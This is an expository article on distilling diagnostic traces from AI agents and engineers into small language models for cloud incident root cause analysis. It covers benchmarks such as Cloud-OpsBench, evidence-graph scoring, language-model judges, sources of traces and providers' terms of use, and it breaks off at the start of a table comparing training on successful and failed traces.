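# Fine-tuning small language models on diagnostic traces from expert agents and engineers

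## Diagnostic traces, and why train a small model on them

A diagnostic trace is the ordered record of how a human engineer or an AI agent investigated a system failure. It contains the investigator's written reasoning, every query or command and its output, and the final diagnosis. Fine-tuning a small language model on such traces means continuing its training on a stronger investigator's records, in the hope that it will investigate new failures in a similar way. Most of the experiments come from cloud and network operations, where on-call engineers have to explain failures quickly.

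### Incidents and their causes

A service incident is a period in which a running service fails its users or slows down. Large online services consist of many small programs, or microservices, that call one another over a network. A web shop might have separate ones for the cart, payment and shipping quotes. A fault in one of them shows up in the programs that depend on it. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a test shop in which a slow shipping service makes the checkout and the front end look slow as well.

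Engineers see the inside of such a system through its telemetry, the data that it produces while running. Metrics are numbers taken at regular intervals, such as processor load. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they work. Request records follow one user's request from program to program, with the time spent in each. (Engineers often call request records "traces" too, but they are a different thing from a diagnostic trace.)

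Root cause analysis means finding which component failed and how, as distinct from the components that only show symptoms. It can take an engineer tens of minutes per incident, partly because the most alarming signal is often not the cause. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigated a burst of slow responses in a telecom system. The agent found the right time window but blamed a network-error counter on one machine because it had made the largest jump, although that counter was always noisy under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated package in which a program runs). The processor reading had risen only modestly, but from near zero, and an engineer who knew the system would have given that more weight.

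### Agents, tools and the harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a request for the last log lines of the payment service. An ordinary program runs the call and adds the output, called the observation, to the text that the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a step limit.

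The harness is the program around the model. It supplies the instructions, tools, step limit and answer format. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark of 754 failures that they deliberately caused in real systems and then froze so that every agent sees the same evidence. Its harness, for example, gives the agent a description of the symptoms, a list of permitted component and fault names, and twelve tools for listing the parts of the system, reading logs and configuration, testing connections and opening source code. In the main experiments, the agent has at most 20 steps.

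The harness affects the result even when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in a plain loop and then inside Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. On the larger of their two test systems, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 55% to 67%. A trace therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and some of the model's apparent skill may come from the harness.

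### One trace, step by step

One Cloud-OpsBench incident, simple enough to follow in full, takes place in Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop made of 11 microservices that runs on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is software that runs and supervises programs across a group of machines. Its basic unit is the Pod, one running copy of a program. Pods come and go, so other programs contact them through a Service, a fixed address that spreads requests over the Pods behind it.

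Kubernetes uses labels, small tags such as *app=currencyservice*, to match Pods to a Service. Each Service has a selector, a list of labels, and forwards requests only to Pods that carry all of them. The addresses of the matching Pods are the Service's endpoints.

In this incident, the selector of the shop's currency Service required two labels, *app=currencyservice* and *env=production*, but the currency Pods lacked the second. No Pod matched, so the Service had no endpoints and requests to it failed. The fault was in the configuration, not the program. A short trace of the investigation could look like this, with facts and tools from the benchmark and illustrative wording for the reasoning:

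| Step | Written reasoning | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Currency conversion is failing. Check whether the Service has any Pods behind it. | List the endpoints of the currency Service | The list is empty |
| 2 | Nothing is receiving requests. Find out which labels the Service requires. | Describe the currency Service | The selector requires *app=currencyservice* and *env=production* |
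| 3 | Compare this with the labels on the Pods. | List the Pods with their labels | The currency Pods have no *env=production* label |
| 4 | The selector asks for a label that the Pods lack. | Submit the diagnosis | Component: currency Service. Fault: selector mismatch |

Human engineers follow much the same order. Kubernetes' official troubleshooting guide, *Debug Pods*, tells them to check first that the Service has endpoints and, if it has none, to list the Pods by the labels the Service uses. There are other good routes, such as reading the application's configuration file, which would have shown both the selector and the Pod labels and replaced steps 2 and 3.

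Leaving out step 3 would not have changed the answer. That happened in a similar Cloud-OpsBench incident, which concerned the shop's shipping Service. The agent saw that there were no endpoints and that the selector read *app=shipping_service*, and it correctly reported a mismatch. It never looked at the Pods, whose label was *app=shippingservice*, without the underscore. Its answer was right, but it was partly a guess, and a student trained on that trace would have an example of stopping early. (How to score such a diagnosis is a separate problem.)

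It is useful to keep the whole record of a diagnosis, and not only the answer, because engineers act on it, as Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Fault Localization*. Someone about to restart or reconfigure a live system needs to see the evidence. The record is also needed to learn from a wrong diagnosis, since someone has to find the step where it went wrong. Lu, Fang and colleagues collected 5,000 traces from nine kinds of agent and divided each into steps with a thought, an action and a result.

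### Teacher and student

A language model acquires its abilities by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. If the examples are traces, the model learns to produce the first tool call from the description of the symptoms, the second from everything up to and including the first observation, and so on to the diagnosis. On a new incident, it then tends to write next steps like those in the examples. The training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so it doesn't need to see the examples again.

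Distillation is fine-tuning a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. A human engineer can also be the teacher if somebody has recorded the investigation in enough detail. The method requires only the teacher's text, so it also works with commercial models whose weights are private. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) lists access to such models among the reasons for distilling agents, along with cheaper operation and the chance for an agent to learn from its own earlier work.

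A simpler way to use old traces is to paste a few of them into the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by storing successful investigations by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each new incident, they gave three cheaper models the three stored traces with the most similar symptoms. On Online Boutique, the average share of correct diagnoses rose from 70% to 79%. On TrainTicket, a ticket-booking system with 41 microservices, it fell slightly, from 58% to 56%. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a retrieved trace may mislead the investigation. Still, the improvement on Online Boutique indicates that traces contain something another model can use. Fine-tuning is an attempt to teach a model this from many traces at once, so that it doesn't depend on three well-matched ones.

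### Why a small model

In this field, a small language model is usually one with published weights that an organisation can download and run on its own hardware. Most have between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, also called parameters. Organisations want them to reduce costs and protect confidentiality.

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues compared the cost and accuracy of large commercial models and small models that nobody had tuned for the task, giving both the same prompts. The incidents came from Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a benchmark of 335 failures in three business systems with over 68 gigabytes of telemetry. An answer counted only if every requested part was right, and those parts could include the component, the type of fault and the time. Claude Opus 5 answered 10.5% of incidents correctly, at $42.1 per 1,000 incidents, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 10.6%, at $28.5. Three small models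 (Gemma 3 in its 4-billion and 12-billion versions, and gpt-oss-20b) answered 3.7–3.9%, at $0.2–0.4. The large models were nearly three times as accurate and at least seventy times as expensive.

The team ran all the models through Amazon's cloud, so the lower price doesn't reflect the cost of owning a machine, which a company pays whether or not anything fails. At $42 per 1,000 incidents, each incident costs about four cents, which few companies would notice.

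More importantly, each model had to answer from one prepared prompt, a summary of signals that a statistical filter had flagged as unusual, and could not ask for anything else, unlike in the investigation shown in the table above. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-5.5, an earlier model, investigate OpenRCA incidents interactively inside Codex, it answered 44.9% of the queries correctly. The two experiments also differ in ways other than the tools, but a gap that wide suggests that a good part of the failures on the single prompt came from the set-up rather than the models' limits. Even with tools, GPT-5.5 failed on more than half of the queries.

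Interactive work is also expensive, because the model rereads a growing text at every step. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured models' scores and costs on Kubernetes incidents that IBM had prepared, allowing up to 100 turns for each. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the responsible components, and it loses points for each component it names wrongly. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), published in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, at $5.38 per incident. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model at the upper end of the small range, scored 37% at $0.14. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

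The room for improvement through training depends heavily on the size of the student model. On Online Boutique, Wang and colleagues found that untuned Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) diagnosed 21% of incidents correctly, Qwen3-14B 42% and Qwen3.5-27B 72%, compared with 68% for GPT-5. On the larger TrainTicket system, the three Qwen models scored 26%, 25% and 56%, and GPT-5 again scored 68%. The case for training is clearest for models of about 14 billion parameters and below. At around 30 billion, anyone planning to fine-tune should first test how well a recent model does without it.

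Confidentiality may be the stronger reason. Using a commercial model means sending logs, configuration and other operational data outside the organisation, which many organisations restrict. A model on the organisation's own hardware avoids the problem during diagnosis, but not automatically during training. If the teacher is a commercial model investigating the organisation's real incidents, it receives the same data. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check their training examples, which was harmless because the examples came from public benchmark data. For production, they suggest using a self-hosted model for the checks. An organisation with strict rules would have to use a self-hosted model, simulated incidents, or records from its own engineers.

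### What the record holds

Records from engineers have their own difficulty, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with an incident at a large cloud provider. On 15 June, an on-call engineer saw a database's active sessions fall from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was at fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing it had not helped. The cause was a container whose processor load had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and a restart fixed it. The engineer noted the chain of effects and that the session count is an unreliable signal. When a similar alert came in for another service on 21 June, the same engineer went straight to the right two measurements, found the faulty container and restarted it.

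A trace of the second investigation would be short, correct and efficient, and most standards would rate it an excellent training example. It would show where the engineer looked but not why they ignored the database, because they had learned to do that from a mistake six days earlier. This engineer wrote the lesson down. According to Huang and colleagues, much of this knowledge exists only in hand-written guides or in people's heads. An AI teacher usually writes more of its reasoning into the trace, but Luo and colleagues argue that an agent's trace is evidence of competence in one case, not the competence itself. A trace also mixes habits worth copying with details that matter only to that incident, such as the name of the currency Service.

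Training a model this way raises the questions of which parts of an expert's skill the traces record and which of those parts the student model learns.

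## Judging a diagnosis by its answer and its evidence

Anyone who collects traces for training first needs a standard for a good diagnosis. A team that requires evidence as well as a right answer would reject the shipping Service investigation, because the agent never looked at the Pods' labels. A team that checks only answers would train on it. The team later uses the same standard to judge whether the student has improved, and if it scores only answers, it won't notice that a student has learned to stop investigating early.

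Checking evidence also requires recording the full output of every tool call. A team that saved only the commands and final answers usually can't recover the outputs, because the system has changed since the incident.

### Right answers

Outcome accuracy is the share of incidents in which every requested part of the final diagnosis is right. Lu and colleagues based accuracy on the responsible service alone. Wang and colleagues asked for both the faulty component and the type of fault, and counted a missing part as wrong. Because the two studies scored different parts of the diagnosis, their percentages aren't directly comparable.

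An agent can identify the right component but the wrong fault type, or the reverse. On the Online Boutique shop, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of incidents and the right fault type in 69%, and it got both right in 68%. A Pod's status often shows which component has a problem, but several faults can produce the same status. On TrainTicket, where many services share a database, Qwen3.5-Plus named the right fault type more often (79%) than the right component (67%). When the database fails, the errors appear in the logs of the services that use it, and an agent may blame one of those services.

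Outcome accuracy is easy to compute when the testers caused the failure themselves and know the answer, but a guess can be right. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) gives an example from a data pipeline, a chain of programs that turns raw records into reports. A dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million, because one table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table. One inspected the exchange rates and the payments and followed the error downstream, while the other read the dashboard figure and a build log, then guessed.

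Both agents have the same outcome accuracy. Kwok and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 48% across seven commercial models. On average, 18% of a model's right answers came from investigations that covered less than half of the expected evidence.

### The evidence graph

Wang and colleagues built Cloud-OpsBench to score the evidence as well as the answer. The November 2026 version has 754 incidents covering 57 types of fault, from wrong passwords and full quotas to bugs in the shop's own code. AI agents planned each failure, caused it in a real Kubernetes cluster and checked that it had taken effect, because Kubernetes can hide a fault, for example by starting a Pod on another machine. The team rejected 46 of the 800 planned failures because they produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms.

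The team then ran the benchmark's twelve diagnostic tools on each broken system and stored the outputs, an average of 599 per incident for Online Boutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. During a test, the agent chooses its own tool calls and receives the stored outputs.

For each incident, annotators wrote an evidence graph. It lists the facts that an investigation has to establish, called milestones, and the ways in which they can add up to a complete case. The currency Service incident has four:

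- M1: the Service has no endpoints.
- M2: the Service's selector requires both *app=currencyservice* and *env=production*.
- M3: the currency Pods lack *env=production*.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the selector and the Pod labels.

An investigation is complete if it establishes M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3)). The agent has to see the symptom (M1), and then either compare the selector (M2) with the labels (M3) itself or find both in one file (M4). Different calls can establish the same milestone. For example, either listing the Pods with their labels or describing one of them establishes M3. On average, each incident has three milestones and each milestone has about three acceptable sources.

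*Milestone coverage* turns the rule into a score between 0 and 1. Each milestone counts as 1 if established and 0 if missing. Parts joined by "and" are averaged, and alternatives joined by "or" take the highest score among them. An investigation has *evidence closure* only if its coverage is 1. The table applies the rule to four investigations that all end in the right answer. Wang and colleagues work through the first three, and the fourth follows from the same arithmetic.

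| Milestones established | Coverage | Evidence closure |
|---|---|---|
| M1, M2 and M3 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | Yes |
| M1 and M4 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | Yes |
| M1 and M2 | (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75 | No |
| M4 only | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 | No |

The agent that established only M1 and M2 knew what the Service required but had not checked what the Pods offered. The agent that established only M4 saw the mismatch but scores lower because it never confirmed that requests were failing for that reason. The annotators wanted a chain of evidence from the reported symptom to the cause. An engineer who cares mostly about the repair might weigh the two diagnoses differently.

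Extra calls don't reduce coverage. Wang and colleagues measure waste separately, as the share of calls that repeat an earlier call with the same tool and arguments. A further score for order credits a milestone only if the agent had already established the facts it depends on. M2 and M3 can come in either order, but both should follow M1.

### Eleven models compared

Wang and colleagues ran eleven models in the same plain loop of up to 20 steps. All figures are percentages, and OB and TT stand for Online Boutique and TrainTicket.

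| Model | Accuracy OB | Closure OB | Repeated calls OB | Accuracy TT | Closure TT | Repeated calls TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 0 | 68 | 40 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78 | 65 | 0 | 53 | 35 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66 | 64 | 1 | 62 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 62 | 0 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 56 | 1 | 42 | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 | 57 | 0 | 63 | 51 | 0 |
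| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59 | 44 | 0 | 64 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 34 | 2 | 26 | 33 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72 | 64 | 1 | 56 | 42 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 55 | 26 | 25 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 19 | 45 | 26 | 26 | 22 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, so the best current agents would probably score higher. The differences between accuracy and closure are more useful here than the ranking.

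GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33.1% of all Online Boutique incidents, about half of its right answers there, and in 29.4% of all TrainTicket incidents. It took fewer than six steps per incident and almost never repeated a call, but it often stopped before the last check. If a team used GPT-5 as a teacher, about 68 of every 100 Online Boutique traces would pass a test of the answer, but only about 35 would pass a test of both answer and evidence.

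Qwen3-14B had the opposite problem. In 21.7% of Online Boutique incidents and 18.1% of TrainTicket incidents, it gathered all the necessary evidence but still gave the wrong answer. On Online Boutique, this happened in roughly two in five of the investigations where it had gathered all the evidence. Teaching such a model to make more checks wouldn't address those cases, because it needs to learn how to interpret the evidence it already has.

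The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, used nearly 16 steps per Online Boutique incident, but 45% of its calls repeated earlier ones. Its investigations were long but usually incomplete, reaching closure in only 19% of incidents.

A low closure rate could also mean that the annotators had missed valid routes to the answer. To test this, Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 100 right-but-incomplete traces from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. In 95 of them, evidence was in fact missing. In 73 of those, the agent had stopped at a log line or event that pointed to the fault and hadn't checked the configuration or resource behind it. In the other 22, the agent had guessed while its evidence still fitted other explanations. The remaining five traces had established the cause through evidence that the graph didn't list. Counting those five as complete would change the closure rates by less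 than two percentage points.

Two of the team's examples show how convincing such a diagnosis can look. In a TrainTicket incident, the login service couldn't reach its database. The agent found that the service was calling port 34001, confirmed that the connection failed, and correctly reported that the port was wrong. But it never checked the database's actual port, which was 3306, and the connection would also have failed if the database had been down.

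In an Online Boutique incident, the response time for the slowest 10% of requests to the product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, although it had the tool to find the three-second pause in one function. The agent's coverage was one third.

The harness affects closure more than accuracy. When Wang and colleagues moved GLM-5.1 from the plain loop to Codex, with a budget of 50 tool calls in each, accuracy on TrainTicket rose by 12 points, while closure rose from 38% to 81%. On Online Boutique, closure rose from 68% to 83%, but Codex used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Comparisons between a student and its untuned original should therefore use the same harness and budget for both. Otherwise, an effect of the harness may be mistaken for an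 effect of training, or the reverse.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily explain its answers better. Lu and colleagues annotated the path each of 500 failures took from service to service, and scored how well the agents reconstructed the links in it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls for both missing and invented links. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness raised accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the link score among correct diagnoses only rose from 0.66 to 0.67, and no agent in the study scored higher. The agents reported these links in a final summary and didn't have to check them with a query, so the measure is looser than evidence closure.

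### Limits of evidence graphs

An evidence graph records whether a fact appeared in a tool's output. It can't show whether the agent read the fact correctly or relied on it, as Qwen3-14B's complete but wrong investigations demonstrate. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their evidence score. Closure is therefore useful only together with accuracy.

The graphs also depend on the annotators' choices. Wang and colleagues had two experienced reviewers check every graph, with a third settling disagreements, and revised 9.4% of them. They deliberately give no closure to an agent that finds the cause by elimination, because they think someone about to repair a system should have seen the faulty part. This rule is reasonable for operations, but it reflects what a repair requires as well as whether the agent knows the cause.

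Benchmarks also differ in how detailed their evidence checks are. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) describes the RCA100 dataset, which has 661 evidence checkpoints for 103 incidents. That is about six per incident, twice as many as in Cloud-OpsBench. Comparing closure rates across benchmarks is therefore not very informative.

Some incidents can't support a graph. Microsoft's OpenRCA benchmark labels only the root cause, and *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) separates errors in reasoning from cases where the available data contain no sign of the labelled cause. In those cases, a correct answer can only be a guess, and training on a trace that ends in one teaches the model to guess. Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping only incidents where the tools could show the required facts.

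Each Cloud-OpsBench incident has a single fault, while real systems usually have several things going wrong at once, most of them harmless. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on live systems and added small, unrelated disturbances that cleared up by themselves. With these disturbances, every combination of agent and model diagnosed fewer failures correctly. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to take the first plausible anomaly for the cause, and some found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it didn't fit that explanation. A student that reaches closure on single-fault incidents may therefore not do so when unrelated problems are present.

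Clark and colleagues also object to frozen snapshots themselves, because replaying stored outputs removes much of what they think a benchmark should measure, including the ability to try something and watch how the system responds. They add that some of Cloud-OpsBench's faults come from a tool that slows down processors or networks from outside, which leaves no defect to repair. These faults make up the hardest group of incidents on TrainTicket. GPT-5 got none of that group right, compared with 88% of the easy group and 89% of the medium group.

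During replay, an agent that asks for something the team didn't store gets an error or an empty result. In the currency incident, an empty list was the main clue, so an agent could mistake a gap in the recording for a fact about the system.

Evidence in a live system changes from run to run, so two agents never face exactly the same incident. This makes small differences between a student and its untuned original hard to measure. Replaying snapshots is better for that comparison, and a live system is a useful further test before anyone relies on the result.

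### Answers in free text

Cloud-OpsBench gives agents a list of permitted component and fault names, so a program can check the answer. Elsewhere, agents usually describe the cause in their own words, and somebody has to decide whether the description is right.

Checking only whether the repair works can miss a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found that when an agent's diagnosis was wrong, its repair still succeeded in 22–62% of runs, depending on the agent and on whether there were disturbances. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. These repairs may be fine for the users of the service, but the resulting traces would be poor examples for teaching diagnosis.

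Scoring by exact labels or keywords is repeatable but strict. Clark and colleagues report that agents often gave correct answers that were scored as wrong because they didn't match the expected label. In Edge Delta's *Can a model you host yourself diagnose incidents like a frontier one?*, a vendor's test of its own model, the same answers scored 0.60 by keywords and 0.95 when another model judged them. Scoring by similarity to a reference text can be too lenient. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* that similarity scores can hide a partly wrong diagnosis, since a sentence that names the wrong service may otherwise be nearly identical to the reference.

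The usual alternative is to have a language model grade the answer. Clark and colleagues gave their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a description of the true cause and nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault was, what it was and how far its effects reached. It agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. With the same questions, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agreed with the expert on 85% and 88% of diagnoses, and with each other on 97%. The team concludes that the verdict depends mainly on the questions rather than the model. The two models may also have agreed because they shared some mistakes, which agreement between judges can't reveal. In either case, a judge that differs from an expert on 12 or 15 diagnoses in 100 provides weak support for a claim that fine-tuning added three points.

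Judges also make mistakes about evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on about 90% of runs. In one disagreement, the judge accepted claims about photographs that the evidence didn't fully support. In another, it rejected a correct answer because the agent hadn't opened a particular page. An evidence graph that is missing an alternative path leads to the same error.

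A judge that sees only the final answer can't detect a bad investigation that reached a good answer. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed this on a simulated support desk by inserting faults into correct runs, including four types that left the final reply unchanged. A judge model with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these, but it would have flagged the clean runs just as often because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk was scripted and much simpler than a cloud system, so the perfect score probably won't carry over. The comparison with clean runs is worth copying, because without it a judge that flags many runs can look accurate.

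A judge that reads the steps can find errors that an evidence graph misses. Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 traces, including invented alerts or logs and belief in a theory that later evidence contradicted. Two team members checked 30 of the judged traces and agreed closely, but those were only about 1% of the total, which is weak evidence that the other judgments are reliable.

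Finally, a judge may favour text from its own model family. Riddell and colleagues chose a judge that was not among the models under test. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of faults in heavy-vehicle software, used Claude Sonnet 5 both to write the diagnoses and as one of two judges, and therefore reported the judges' ratings separately from those of human experts. But in *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to security breaches, three judges from different families applied a detailed rubric, and none gave noticeably higher scores to its own family. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, they also agreed closely with a security expert, though they were slightly stricter. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, used Sonnet 4.6 to grade agents that ran on Sonnet 4.6, and the other two judges agreed with the expert less often. If a team fine-tunes a student on Claude's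 traces, a Claude judge could reward the student for writing like Claude, so a judge from another family is safer.

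## Collecting and selecting traces

Teams can get diagnostic traces from AI agents that investigate deliberately caused faults, from agents that work on real incidents, and from human engineers. Traces from each source leave something out. Teams must then choose which traces to train on. Research on operations includes few controlled experiments on that choice, so most of the evidence comes from agents that write code or work in a terminal.

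### Agents on injected faults

The easiest way to collect many traces is to cause faults in a test system and let a strong agent investigate them. The team knows the cause of each fault, can save every tool output and can run the agent on the same fault again.

Wang and colleagues first presented Cloud-OpsBench in early 2026, partly as a source of traces for fine-tuning small models. That version had 452 incidents. In the November version, they describe the benchmark as an evaluation tool and leave "diagnostic skill distillation" to future research. They also leave open whether skills learned on one system or type of fault help with others.

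A model can't learn from injected faults what is normal for a system over a long time. Cloud-OpsBench excludes faults that an investigator could recognise only from months of earlier behaviour. In the telecom incident described earlier, an engineer would have known that the network-error counter was always noisy. An agent in a newly built test shop has no such history to learn from.

Teams can improve traces while collecting them, for example by adding instructions that target the agents' recurring mistakes. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes doing this with agents that fine-tune other models. In samples of 100 traces before and after the change, the share good enough to keep rose from 42% to 56%.

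*Terminal-World* (2026) gave the teacher a written guideline for each terminal task and deleted the guideline before training. Students trained with the guideline left in did worse. For diagnosis, the equivalent would be to give the teacher a runbook, an engineers' guide to handling a known problem. If the hint comes too close to the answer, though, the teacher may go straight to the faulty component without stating a reason, and the trace would look like a lucky guess once the hint is deleted.

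### Hidden reasoning

The tool calls and outputs in a trace are usually complete, but the reasoning may not be. OpenAI returns only a summary of its reasoning models' raw reasoning, and Anthropic has generally done the same since Claude 4 in 2025. In the currency Service example, a trace without reasoning would show the agent listing the endpoints and then describing the Service, but not why the empty list led to the second step.

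Public training sets also lack some of the teacher models' own reasoning. For example, the traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 used for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, include it on only some turns.

When a teacher model's reasoning is hidden, a harness can partly make up for the missing text by asking the agent to explain itself in its visible output. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Yang, Tao and colleagues used a harness called Terminus-2, which requires an analysis and a plan with each set of commands. These explanations are useful training text, but they may not match the reasoning that produced the commands. A team that runs an open-weight teacher avoids this problem because it can record everything the model generates.

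### Agents in production

An agent that already handles real incidents produces logs without extra work, and it encounters problems that nobody thought to inject. But its logs rarely come with a verified cause. A successful repair is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, since Clark and colleagues found that repairs often worked after a wrong diagnosis. The logs may also be incomplete, because many harnesses replace earlier steps with a summary when the text gets too long.

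Training on old logs can make a student model worse. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Qwen3.5-27B solved an average of 47.0% of the tasks across two harnesses before training on about 35,800 logs from a mixture of existing agents, and 36.7% afterward.

The team then used the logs only as a source of problems. They recovered the task behind each log, rebuilt the files the agent had worked on, and had a stronger teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, solve the task again. The student trained on the new traces solved 52.1%. The new traces had a better teacher and a more consistent style, so the experiment can't show what was wrong with the old logs, but it does show that a log's task can be more useful for training than its solution.

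Repeating the logged commands recovered enough material to rebuild only 40% of the terminal tasks. An agent raised this to 93.5% by filling in missing files. Rebuilding a cloud incident would be harder, because the evidence is spread across many programs and changes by the minute. An organisation that wants to reuse its incidents would need to save the relevant telemetry and configuration during each incident.

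### Engineers' records

Engineers leave three main kinds of record:

- A runbook lists the checks for a known type of problem, often in order. It contains no outputs from a particular incident.
- An incident report gives the symptoms, cause and repair of one incident. The writer usually knows the answer by then, so wrong turns tend to disappear.
- A recorded terminal session contains commands and outputs, including the wrong turns. It doesn't show why the engineer ran them, or what they saw on a dashboard or heard from a colleague.

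Early work used incident reports, which companies already had in large numbers. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmed and colleagues at Microsoft used records of more than 40,000 incidents to fine-tune and test models from the GPT-3 family. Given an incident's title and summary, a model had to write the likely cause or a way to limit the damage. It learned to connect descriptions with causes but not to investigate, because it never queried the system.

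Retrieval soon overtook this approach. Zhang and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) that GPT-4 did better when its prompt included a few similar past incidents. It beat the fine-tuned GPT-3 by an average of 24.8% across measures of text quality, and incident owners judged its answers more correct. GPT-4 was a much stronger model, so this wasn't a clean test of retrieval against fine-tuning. Later research turned to agents that query the system themselves.

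Written cases are still being collected for agents. The openEuler operating system community's *witty-ops-cases* archives real faults, from failed services to errors on AI hardware, as material for a diagnostic agent. An agent could investigate a reconstruction of one of these incidents, and its diagnosis could be checked against the cause in the engineer's report.

General procedures may help models less than whole traces. Wang and colleagues also condensed GPT-5's successful investigations into runbook-style guidance and gave it to the three cheaper models they had tested with whole traces. On Online Boutique, the models' average accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%, a much smaller gain than with whole traces. On TrainTicket, it rose from 58% to 60%, whereas whole traces had slightly lowered it. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 70% to 63% on Online Boutique when given the guidance.

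None of these sources discusses unsolved incidents in much detail. A team can't check a diagnosis without knowing the cause, and selection rules often remove unsolved cases anyway. For example, *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes a coding agent, discarded every software issue that the agent's teacher never solved. A student trained only on solved incidents has no examples of an investigator stopping and reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

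One way to keep such examples is to judge them separately. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), the instructions for the reviewing model allow it to keep a trace that ends in "an honest stopping point at an unresolved obstacle".

### What the providers' terms allow

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, the customer owns the output but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". A customer who breaks this rule may be liable for indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise mostly excludes. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, still refer to the agreement and add no separate rule about training on output. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) listed exceptions, including one for models mainly intended to categorise, classify or organise data.

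Anthropic's restriction is broader. Its *K12 terms*, for schools, prohibit using the service to build a competing product or service, including training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same prohibition from Anthropic's general Commercial Terms. The 17 June 2025 version of those terms also gives customers ownership of the output. Google's Gemini API terms likewise prohibit using the service to develop models that compete with it.

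It is unclear whether a small model that diagnoses one company's Kubernetes failures competes with these providers. A model for internal use seems less like competition than one the company sells, but OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that can investigate failures. A company that plans to rely on such a student should ask the provider for written permission.

Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat. Anthropic called distillation itself a legitimate training method but objected to how these companies had done it.

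Many research teams use open-weight teachers instead, although they still have to read the model's licence. Together AI, for example, used Qwen3-Coder-480B to produce the 258,134 coding traces in its *CoderForge-Preview*.

### Failed investigations

Experiments do not consistently favor training only on successful traces. The table shows success rates on Terminal-Bench, with the number of training traces in brackets. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) and Terminal-World used version 2.0, while Terminal-Universe used version 2.1, so the rates are best compared within each row.

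| Experiment | Student | Successful traces only | Successful and failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
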